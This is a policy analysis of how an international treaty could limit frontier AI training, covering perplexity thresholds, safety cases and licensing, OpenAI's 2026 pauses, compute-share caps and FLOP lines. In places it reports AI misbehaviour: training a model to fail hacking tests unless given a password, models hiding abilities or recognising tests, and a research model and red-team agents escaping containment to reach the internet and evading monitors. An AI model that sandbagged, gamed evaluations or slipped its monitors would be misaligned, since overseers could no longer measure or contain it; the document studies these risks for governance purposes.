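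Microsoft has already reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's evaluation data.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent on nine of ten yes-or-no questions and 1 per cent on the tenth, so its average loss is 0.92. A second model gives the right answer 60 per cent on six questions and 40 per cent on four. It gets three more questions wrong, but its average loss is only 0.67, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes. This matters less for averages over huge texts than for a single test, but a treaty's threshold might have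 to separate models whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

No one knows the lowest possible score either, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If it were 0.60 (an invented figure), an improvement from 0.97 to 0.91 would close 16 per cent of the gap to that minimum, while one from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 38 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the minimum. If he is right, equally spaced limits on the score would allow larger leaps at each step.

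### Could rival states agree on the tests?

Test writers usually hide their questions so that developers can't train a model on the answers. Under a ceiling on test scores, a developer would want its model to score badly, and could train it to fail if the questions were known. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily worsen its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

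The two governments could probably agree on secret text for a perplexity test. Each could supply half, in agreed proportions of English, Chinese and computer code, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its half before the run. The fingerprint would reveal any later change without revealing the text. If a government leaked its half to its own companies, their models would probably do suspiciously badly on that half, so the treaty could judge each model by the better of its two scores. Inspectors would still need to know that they were testing the model the developer had trained.

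Tests for dangerous abilities would be much harder to share. A good hacking test may contain unknown flaws in real software, which an intelligence agency would rather keep for its own use, and a good weapons test reveals what its designers know about making weapons. Secrecy also helps less when the developer knows the subject of the test, because it could train its model to do badly on all hacking tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Inspectors might recover the hidden ability by training the model further, but they would need access to its weights, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other.

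## Could each run be judged separately before it starts?

Neither FLOP totals nor test scores measure how well a laboratory contains its model. A treaty could account for this by forbidding each run until a regulator had examined and approved its safety case.

### Moving the burden of proof

Belfield would introduce approval in steps, starting with notification. The steps differ most when the regulator has reviewed a run and still can't tell whether it is dangerous.

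| Step | What the developer must provide | What happens if the regulator is still unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Notice of the planned run | The run goes ahead |
| Risk assessment | A safety case, which outsiders may review | The run goes ahead unless the government finds grounds to stop it |
| Approval | A safety case that satisfies the regulator | The run does not go ahead |

Only approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is sensible because the developer knows far more about the run than any official and can do experiments to learn more.

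Belfield expected little extra work, because only a few companies could attempt frontier runs, once or twice a year each, and they already assessed the risks when planning them. That pace is out of date, as OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra less than a month after Astra's release, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Under the definitions in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training) or deploy. For a training run, the main claim might be that the chance of a catastrophe before release is below one in 200,000, which is each run's share of the risk budget worked out earlier. Supporting claims might be that the model can't reach the internet and that thieves can't copy its weights.

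Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one outline of an AI safety case for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without the argument in between. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if the testers tried hard and the model wasn't hiding its ability.

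### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI applied something like this system to itself after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Staff used the time to strengthen the company's research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring.

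OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It wanted to do smaller-scale training and tests first, to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the models act as intended and respond to human oversight). OpenAI held the run because it lacked enough evidence that the run was safe, even though nobody had shown it was dangerous, and approval is meant to work the same way.

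The company's new rule for alarms puts the burden of proof in the same place. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August. The 18 August post had described the kinds of evidence the company was collecting but set no result that the smaller runs had to reach. An outsider therefore could not tell from that post whether the evidence was good enough or OpenAI had just decided it had waited long enough.

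On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They found badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software that let them escape their closed environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

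OpenAI's account of this restart is more informative. The company reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though routes that are harder to exploit may remain. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

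### The September guidelines

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published guidelines under which a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The developer would have to explain how it avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how it contains the model and how it would detect an escape. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, staff and AI agents would check the training data, and the developer would store records of agents' actions that nobody could alter. The developer would also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run would be blocked. A strict level might have blocked Astra, which recognised tests about half the time.

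According to thezvi's outline, the documentation should include dissents written as pre-mortems, which assume that the project has failed and explain how it happened. Several senior managers, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers in charge of a run should be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

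The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could complete pre-training without a safety case. A treaty would probably need to cover both stages. Anthropic has shown that a company can hold back pre-training too, by delaying it for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic described the decision as unrelated to any security incident.

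In its account of 18 November, OpenAI said it relied most on containment and monitoring during training, when it was least sure of a model's alignment. It also said that the judgements it makes in its safety reviews before each new stage "may" go to the company's Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator's approval, by contrast, would have to be compulsory.

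### Judging oneself

OpenAI chose the evidence, set the standard and made the decision each time. It did stop valuable work, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. But its record shows why a treaty could not rely on companies to make these decisions themselves.

Months before the July break-in, two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. The company has since disbanded its preparedness team, the third safety group it has disbanded, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

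OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers within about a week of publishing guidelines that call for dissent. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an employee might now hesitate to write a blunt pre-mortem.

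On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to test claims, including the claim that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors' work adds to the safety cases, but the guidelines leave the vetoes with OpenAI's own managers.

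### How safety engineers use safety cases

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. In such industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin developing a system and revise it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases begin much later. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, complain that these cases treat a finished model as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but what makes an aircraft safe to fly, rather than the absence of crashes in testing, is the decisions its engineers made throughout its development.

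Without that earlier work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

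Their criticism is a good argument for reviewing runs before they start. A developer can change its training methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or decide against a design that performs better but hides its reasoning. These choices are much easier to make before training than after. OpenAI's guidelines are a step towards such reviews, because they cover training data, rewards and containment. However, Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate case for each stage, such as pre-training, because a danger may come from how the stages interact.

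They are also sceptical of "risk cases", documents arguing that a system is dangerous, which some AI researchers want assessors to read alongside the safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered risk cases and rejected them. OpenAI's dissents serve a similar purpose. Written objections like these still seem worth having for AI, because there have been few accidents to learn from and they take very little work to produce.

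Another disagreement is about the laboratory's culture. Some AI researchers have implied that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weaker systems. Feakins and colleagues think that culture matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until this year, also complained that AI laboratories work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

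### Evidence from weaker models

Nuclear engineers also have to argue that a reactor will be safe before it is built. They can do so because they can calculate how fuel, water and steel behave. An AI developer has no equivalent calculation for a model it hasn't trained. Its evidence comes from smaller or older models, and the run is usually meant to produce a more capable one.

Tests of a predecessor are poor evidence that the new model will lack a dangerous ability, because abilities can appear suddenly. They are somewhat better evidence that the new model can't escape. But the agents that tested OpenAI's defences were existing models, so the tests show only how well the defences work against those models. A stronger model might find a route they missed. The safest barriers depend least on outwitting the model, such as having no connection to the internet.

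Even tests of the same model cannot rule out rare escapes. If a model makes 10,000 independent attempts at a task without an escape, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the escape rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because 0.9997^10,000 is about 0.05. A training run with a million attempts could still include about 300 escapes. To show with the same confidence, from experience alone, that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 200,000 per run, developers would need about 600,000 runs without a catastrophe.

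The case therefore has to rely on an argument about how safeguards work together. Suppose a model must get past three barriers, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If whatever defeats one barrier usually defeats the others, the chance could be close to one in 100. A regulator would need to examine the claim of independence most closely, since it can change the estimate by a factor of 10,000.

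A regulator could get evidence closer to the final model by approving a run in parts. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it might allow the developer to reach 10^25, then 3 × 10^25, and then finish. After the first part, each decision would rest on tests of the same model at about a third of the compute it would reach next. The cost depends mainly on delay. If the run took a month, two weeks of idle chips would raise the cost of chip time by about half, though the developer could avoid some of this cost by using the chips for other work.

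Approving a run one part at a time would not rule out a sudden jump in ability. If assessors take that possibility seriously, they will refuse any run that goes far beyond earlier models, which would amount to a ban on large advances. If they don't, the safety case may make a run look safe when it isn't. A treaty would have to state how large an advance a developer may make on evidence from a weaker model.

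### When governments are the judges

In 2026 the United States came close to licensing the release of AI models, though not their training. An executive order in June called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House decided to keep the framework secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts the case for such reviews but wants published thresholds and time limits. She points out that export controls have long used public technical limits while keeping the government's assessment methods classified.

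Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the supposedly voluntary scheme was already a form of licensing. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argues that not even the administration knew what a company had to show, so its answer would be "no" until somebody wrote a standard. Few people were available to write one, because officials had dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days and its remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period. Putting the burden of proof on developers is fair only if they can find out what evidence would be enough.

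Politics can also affect how strictly a government treats a company. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, Fable 5 for 18 days. The company was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon, and it said the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create a review agency protected from political and industry pressure.

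Ball is more doubtful about licensing, objecting in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that frontier AI poses too many kinds of risk for one body to handle and that licensing would concentrate too much power. A treaty could answer the first objection by covering only catastrophic harm, but licensing would still concentrate power.

In an agreement between rivals, members would probably worry more about lenient regulators than harsh ones. A government that approves its own company's run gets most of the benefit, while other countries share the risk. Differences between regulators make this problem worse if companies can choose where to train. Suppose five regulators each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous run, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could apply to all five would have a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one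 approval. Members would therefore need to tell each other when they refuse a run, and treat another member's refusal as a reason to refuse it too.

OpenAI has been reluctant to give governments a veto. Its June proposals for American law would require evaluations of the most capable models, but government evaluators could recommend safeguards and not block a release, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Its later proposal for successive capability limits would require developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, but left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom.

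### National or international approval

Belfield would have national regulators judge the runs and his International AI Agency certify the regulators. This keeps commercial and military secrets within each country. It also needs fewer international assessors, because the agency would examine a handful of regulators instead of every run. But a certified regulator could still approve a reckless run by a national champion, and other members might hesitate to cut off a country's chip supply over one disputed decision.

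Common standards would make such decisions easier to challenge. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to define what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be, partly because some countries have much less technical expertise than others. But Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety cases into fixed rules, since their strength is that engineers can fit the argument to the system. A treaty could set a few conditions that are easy to state, such as no live internet access during training and an automatic stop when nobody answers an alarm. Regulators could then judge the rest of each case on its merits.

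Approval by an international body would apply one standard to everyone and take the decision away from governments with a stake in the run. But the body would need many more experts, and they would need access to much more information. A thorough safety case lists the weaknesses a laboratory has found in its own defences, which a foreign intelligence agency would want to steal. If Washington and Beijing could each veto a run, either might also reject a safe one to hold back the other, or demand a trade concession in return for approval.

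Among allies, Rasser's suggestion of mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' reviews, seems more practical than an international licensing body. The United States and China would probably accept no more than national approval combined with international review of selected claims. Foreign assessors might examine how a laboratory isolates its training cluster without seeing the model's design, much as Apollo will test particular claims at OpenAI. They would have to do this before the run started, because if the agency reviewed approvals only afterwards, the exporting states could withhold the next generation of chips from a careless member, but the dangerous model would already exist.

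## Is a single training run the right thing to limit?

FLOP limits, capability tests and safety cases are all ways to decide whether a single training run goes ahead. But a company also improves its AI through work that stays far below any limit on a single run, so a treaty might slow progress more by limiting something else.

### Progress below the line

Suppose a company tests a thousand ideas for better training methods and uses 10^23 FLOP on each. Together the experiments use 10^26 FLOP, which would trigger Belfield's domestic rule in a single run, but each experiment uses only a thousandth of that. The company can also keep post-training a model it already has. A running total for each model would count repeated post-training, but not the experiments or the computing that existing models use when they write code and run experiments for the company's researchers.

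Research by AI models already seems to contribute a lot to AI progress. METR investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's work, and thezvi describes the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

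Better pre-training may not be necessary for the next advance either. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that developers could turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. That system could then help build more capable ones. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far post-training can go without better pre-training.

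Developers have to train a new model to benefit from most improvements in method, but Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that this would slow progress only slightly. Once AI research is fully automated, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled, or about six times allowing for retraining. The difference is small because training runs get shorter as software improves. Shorter runs on the same chips also use fewer FLOP, so more of them would fall below a fixed limit.

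### The build-up of unused improvements

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks delaying large training runs can also create risks later. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if companies delay these runs but keep improving their software, they build up a "software overhang" of improvements they have discovered but not used. When the runs resume, companies can apply all the improvements at once, and capabilities may jump. In the meantime, the unused methods could spread to other developers, or China could steal them.

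This matters for a system of approvals because many refusals would be delays, with the regulator asking the developer to come back with better evidence.

Suppose a developer can do one training run of 10^26 FLOP each year, and its research triples training efficiency each year, which is at the low end of the estimates. If last year's model scores 1, this year's would score 3, because matching it with last year's methods would have taken three times as much computing. Now suppose a treaty delays this year's run by one year.

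| What happens during the delay | Best model last year | This year | Next year | Largest jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3-fold |
| Large runs stop, research continues | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9-fold |
| Large runs stop, research goes at half speed | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.2-fold |
| Large runs and research both stop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

If research continues, the developer returns to its original path a year later, but nobody has had an intermediate model to study. If research stops too, the developer ends up a year behind. Someone who stole the unused methods at the end of the delay could match last year's model with a ninth of the computing (about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP). If the yearly gain were tenfold, the jump after the delay would be a hundredfold.

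The second row assumes that small experiments can keep research going at full speed. This may be wrong if, as Epoch AI suggests, many improvements help mainly in large runs. Developers who can't do large runs may struggle to find these improvements or to learn which ones work. In that case the third row would be more accurate, even without any limit on research.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* had earlier asked whether a laboratory that paused larger training runs and then resumed them would catch up to where it would have been without the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people who worry about an overhang often assume the laboratory would catch up. They also assume that researchers learn much more from powerful models than from weak ones, since otherwise skipping an intermediate model would be no great loss.

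Larsen and colleagues concede that an overhang does more harm than good only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Governments might also lift the limits gradually, or never. Even in the second row, the delay keeps the best model at 1 instead of 3 for a year, which people could use to improve security or learn how to monitor AI agents.

### Limiting the share of computing

The AI Futures Project would slow the research as well, by limiting the share of its computing that a company uses to make AI more capable. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that American companies should devote at least 70 per cent of their computing to serving customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else.

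*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could measure these shares. The company would log every job on its chips, including the chip type, the hours used and who started the job. For research jobs, it would also record the code and datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. It would then convert the hours into H100-equivalents, so that 1,000 hours on a chip worth 2.5 H100s (an invented ratio) would count as 2,500 H100-hours.

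Staff and AI tools would next classify each job by whether it contributed to capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios and an error estimate. It would also describe about 30 projects classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 5 per cent of the computing in that class belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 79 per cent of the time.

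Finally, an independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that further auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

They illustrate the limit with an example company. The figures are percentages of its computing.

| Use | Without a limit | With a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64 | 19 |
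| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2 | 1 |
| Other service to customers | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research and development | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The capabilities share, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Most of the freed computing goes to paying customers, so the company would get some revenue in return for slower research.

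In a blog post presenting the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by recursive self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

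Limiting the share of its chips that a company uses for capabilities work doesn't limit how much of that work it can do. If a company cut the share from 66 to 20 per cent but acquired 3.3 times as many chips, it would do as much capabilities work as before. A company with 100,000 H100s could still use 20,000 of them for a very large run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take about five months instead of one. So the limit would delay a dangerous run without forbidding it. Setting the same percentage for the United States and China would also preserve the advantage of whichever had more chips, which would probably appeal more to Washington than to Beijing.

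The effect on capabilities may be smaller than the fall from 66 to 20 suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing used for the previous one, so American companies could give up a large share of their computing and lose less ground than one might expect. This is good news for Americans worried about China, but it also means the limit may do less to slow AI down.

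Limiting the share also creates an overhang, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, because companies could move their chips back to capabilities research. The danger would grow the longer the agreement lasted. If it collapsed after several years, its members might have a huge stock of chips ready for a sudden race.

### What counts as capabilities work?

Dean and Larsen count any computing that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these purposes. They admit they can't define the category precisely.

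Suppose a team investigates why a model cheats on its tasks and finds a better way to score its attempts during reinforcement learning. The model cheats less, but it also learns faster. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, this work would use up part of the company's 20 per cent, so the limit could discourage some useful safety research. A narrower definition would protect the research but leave the gain in capability outside the limit.

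Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use the computing outside the limit to greatly improve capabilities. That seems right, but someone would still have to decide how much improvement was too much, and two rival governments might well disagree.

The August proposal from AI Futures Project tries to avoid this judgement by making companies publish their safety research, including most of the code. A company that used the computing set aside for safety to improve its models would then be using its own computing for improvements that its competitors could also use. But companies might keep their newest methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The proposal suggests starting by setting aside about 5 per cent of computing, so that little harm would be done even if companies used all of it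 for capabilities.

The same proposal includes an alternative that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The more AI was speeding up research, the more this rule would slow progress. Auditors would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research, but they would have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research.

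### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft agreement restricts research directly as well as limiting training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary here. If research made training three times as efficient each year, the minimum size of the clusters inspectors monitor would have to fall by two-thirds each year to give the same assurance. The draft's allowance of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would have to fall to less than one chip after three years (16 ÷ 27 is about 0.6). Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor those.

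Sudden advances would give less warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. They also worry that a completely different way of building AI might need so little computing that limits on training runs would hardly affect it.

The draft therefore restricts work on better methods for frontier models, training on consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would sort this research into work that states must monitor and work they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Members would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people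 have the necessary skills.

Restricting research would considerably reduce scientific freedom. A graduate student who found a way to train language models with 10% less computing power might be unable to publish it or explain it to a class. Other scientists couldn't openly check banned results, and the international body could later change the definition of restricted research. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars and hope to do negligible damage outside AI, but they accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but think a race to superintelligence would carry a much greater risk of authoritarian rule.

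American law on such bans is unsettled even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rules violated the First Amendment.

A limit on the share of computing would interfere much less with science. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but they could still investigate and publish what they liked, and the limit wouldn't have to apply to universities. For the same reason, it wouldn't prevent someone from inventing an architecture as important as the transformer.

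### Why a treaty might keep the single run

Large training runs are rare compared with the thousands of small experiments around them. A developer has to plan each large run and reserve the chips for it, so a regulator has a definite point at which to refuse permission.

A rule for single runs is also easier to write because it doesn't depend on what the runs are for. If the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 is illegal whether the developer wants to study safety or sell a chatbot. To enforce a limit on the share, governments would have to agree on the purpose of every large job, perhaps every two weeks. They would also need to know how much computing each company uses in total, including to serve customers.

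Lifland is right that a rule for runs has a similar weakness, since inspectors must check that nobody is training a model on hidden chips. But looking for a very large run is a smaller task. At 40 per cent utilisation, it takes about 8,000 H100s to complete 10^26 FLOP within a year, so inspectors could ignore isolated clusters far below that size and wouldn't have to work out what each small experiment was for.

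A treaty could limit both single training runs and a company's total computing for research and development. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on that total, a progressive tax below the cap and a separate cap on each training run as a backstop. The cap on the total is a fixed amount, so it would not rise as the company bought more chips. The Secure Chips Agreement could begin with the rule for single runs and also require companies to disclose how they divide their computing among different uses. Whether members should later limit that division depends largely on how much software would improve while large runs were on hold. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only days or weeks, which is too short to show how much it would improve.

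## Where should the line be set while the risks are poorly understood?

A rule for single training runs needs a compute threshold, and published proposals range from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. Much of that range exists because some of the proposed thresholds trigger additional requirements while others are ceilings that runs may not exceed. The rest reflects disagreement about how to choose a limit when nobody knows how much compute makes a run dangerous.

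### The proposed levels

Miotti (2023) wrote one of the early treaty drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while working at the AI company Conjecture. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and added their own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would choose the numerical threshold. The table compares both proposals with MIRI's draft and Belfield's trigger.

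| Proposal | Line in FLOP | What happens above it | Compared with models of the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Members forbid the run | A quarter of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) |
| | 10^23, for post-training | Members forbid the run | 1 per cent of the training behind a 10^25 model |
| | 10^22 | The developer declares the run and waits for approval | A four-hundredth of DeepSeek-R1 |
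| Miotti | 10^24 | Members forbid anyone to develop, possess or use the system | A twentieth of GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) |
| | 10^21 | The developer must show that it follows safety rules | Half of GPT-2 (about 2 × 10^21) |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None stated | Institutes audit the model, and members pause development if the risk is unacceptable | Depends on the institutes' choice |
| Belfield | 10^26 | The developer notifies its government and may later need approval | Five times GPT-4 |

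MIRI's levels had not changed by May 2026, when MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated them.

Miotti and MIRI share a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but Miotti's is much harsher because it also covers possession and use. GPT-4 was already on sale in 2023, so its users would have had to give it up. MIRI would let people keep the models they have. Many of the larger ones are free to download, so nobody could stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, that limit would allow roughly $100,000 of computing. The developer in Epoch AI's illustration, who spends $2 million on reinforcement learning to save on pre-training, would spend about 20 times that.

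The lower lines also differ in whom they affect. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would reach Miotti's 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so his rules would cover some hobbyists. MIRI put its lower line ten times higher so that ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident.

Scholefield and colleagues list several other levels. The campaign group PauseAI would regulate models above 10^25. A treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory go above 10^23, and nobody above 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory. A joint laboratory would remove one reason for countries to race, but a model that escaped from it would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from a company.

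Letting the safety institutes set the numerical threshold avoids a guess that may soon be out of date, but governments would sign without knowing what they had agreed to forbid. The burden of proof is also unclear, as it is in Belfield's proposal. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but members have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. If the institutes are undecided, members therefore don't have to pause, even though the institutes haven't been convinced that the model is acceptable.

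### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler distinguish three places to set a threshold relative to the largest existing models: above this frontier (10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in 2024), at it (10^25 to 10^26), or below it (10^24 to 10^25). A threshold above the frontier focuses on the few models most likely to have dangers nobody has seen before, but it may miss risky models that already exist. President Biden's executive order took this approach. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at the frontier, which lets officials check companies' claims about their best current models. Heim and Koessler call a threshold below the frontier very cautious. It gives a large margin of safety but requires paperwork for many models that turn out to be harmless.

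The effects of a ceiling depend on whether it is above, at or below the frontier, meaning the size of the largest existing training runs. A ceiling above the frontier is easy for members to accept because it doesn't stop anyone when they sign, but the first run to approach it will be larger than any that people have studied. A ceiling at the frontier lets developers repeat the largest existing runs with better methods. A ceiling below the frontier prevents developers from replacing their best models with new ones of the same size, so the leading countries have to give something up.

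States have agreed before to cut their arsenals below existing levels. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to each phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But while admirals knew what a battleship could do, a government that gives up a training run of 10^26 FLOP doesn't know whether it would have produced a weapon, a cure for a disease or a model slightly better than existing chatbots.

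Heim and Koessler also suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements in post-training. A regulator who thought danger began at 10^26 would then set the line at 10^25.

### MIRI's reasons for 10^24

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. The ideal limit would therefore be just below the size of the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous system, whether a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Nobody knows how large that run is, and it can't be calculated from scaling laws.

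MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons, and there is anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up research inside the companies. MIRI is particularly worried about models that can do AI research, because if many people had one, it would be much harder to check that nobody was doing forbidden research.

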